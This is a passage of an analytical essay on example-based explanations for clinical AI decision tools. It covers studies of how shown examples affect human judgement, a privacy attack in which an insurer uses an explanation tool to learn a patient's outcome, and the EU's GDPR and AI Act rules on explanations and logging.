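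The choice of examples also affects how well people judge a prediction. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen et al., 2024) compared two displays for telling similar-looking categories apart. One showed training images only from the class the model considered most likely, and the other showed images from several likely classes. People who saw several classes relied less on wrong predictions and made more accurate decisions. This is a good reason for an audit to show the cases for B and C next to those for A, since three patients who did well on A will usually persuade a reviewer who hasn't seen how patients did on the alternatives.

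These studies provide evidence that examples aid judgement, but they did not test the audit itself. Most people can see whether two dogs look alike, but two patient histories with 35 changing measurements are much harder to compare. The studies also did not test whether reviewers can interpret a residual or notice that someone has altered a case base.

A hospital might ask a language model to turn the log into plain prose, which introduces another source of error. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested such explanations of game-playing policies by using them to predict what a policy would do in altered situations. Predictions based on the best existing approach were correct 20% of the time. Checking each claim against the policy before including it raised this to 46%. A language model made the predictions, so the experiment tested the explanations' accuracy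 but not their usefulness to people.

### The privacy of the patients in the explanation

An explanation by example can expose the people whose records it contains. Suppose an insurer knows everything in a man's record except whether he died of his cancer, and can use a tool that displays the patients SimplEx selects and their outcomes. The insurer enters the man's details as if he were a new patient. If he is in the corpus, the input has exactly the same latent representation as his stored record. If that representation is also a corner of the corpus hull that no other patient shares, the only exact mixture gives his record a weight of one. The insurer then learns that he is in the corpus and whether he died of his cancer.

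Removing names doesn't prevent this, because the insurer already knows whose details it entered. Crabbé and colleagues used private, de-identified records. That is a sensible precaution for research, but it does not make a public version of the tool safe. Unusual patients are at greater risk because their representations are more likely to lie at the edge of the hull.

In an early version of *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that explanations which reveal influential training records allowed an attacker to reconstruct significant parts of the training set. The attacker only needs to submit many inputs and collect the records returned. Minorities and special cases were more vulnerable than majority groups.

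The simplest way to protect patients' privacy is to limit who sees their records. A doctor who builds a corpus from her own patients learns nothing new about them. This is a better argument for a personal corpus than the clinicians' lukewarm interest in having one. A review board could examine full records under a duty of confidentiality, while the patient who asked for the explanation sees only a summary. The hospital could also show averages of several patients, but then a reviewer could not look up each case and check whether its outcome was recorded correctly.

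The audit log creates its own risks because it contains data about the new patient and the staff who treated him. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for algorithmic systems and found evidence that some employees resist the practices their organisations impose. They warn that people adapt their behaviour to the records. A doctor who expects a board to read her reasons for overriding the controller may write defensively or find it easier not to override it.

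### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions that a computer makes about them without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that the Act does not replace the GDPR.

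The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the privacy law's right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get that result from the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

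A list of similar applicants would probably not meet that standard on its own, because it does not tell the customer how the system used her own data. Adding feature scores or rerunning the decision with a higher income or a longer credit history would bring it closer. The list also contains other people's data. When a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or protected data about others, the court requires it to give the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A regulator or court that can inspect the cases in confidence is close to the forum that Bovens's definition requires.

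The AI Act's logging duties are not yet in force. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and other articles require companies and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

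Article 12 does not require most systems' logs to identify past cases or their weights. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the reference database the system searched. A hospital that logged its case base would be applying a similar rule voluntarily. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

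Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The July amendments left this article unchanged, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

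Past cases could form part of an Article 86 explanation, since the comparison of A with C is a main element of the controller's choice. They would not explain the system's role in the decision, which depends on whether the doctor weighed the recommendation or simply accepted it. Article 86 would not apply to a treatment controller regulated only as a medical device, because the article does not cover Annex I systems.
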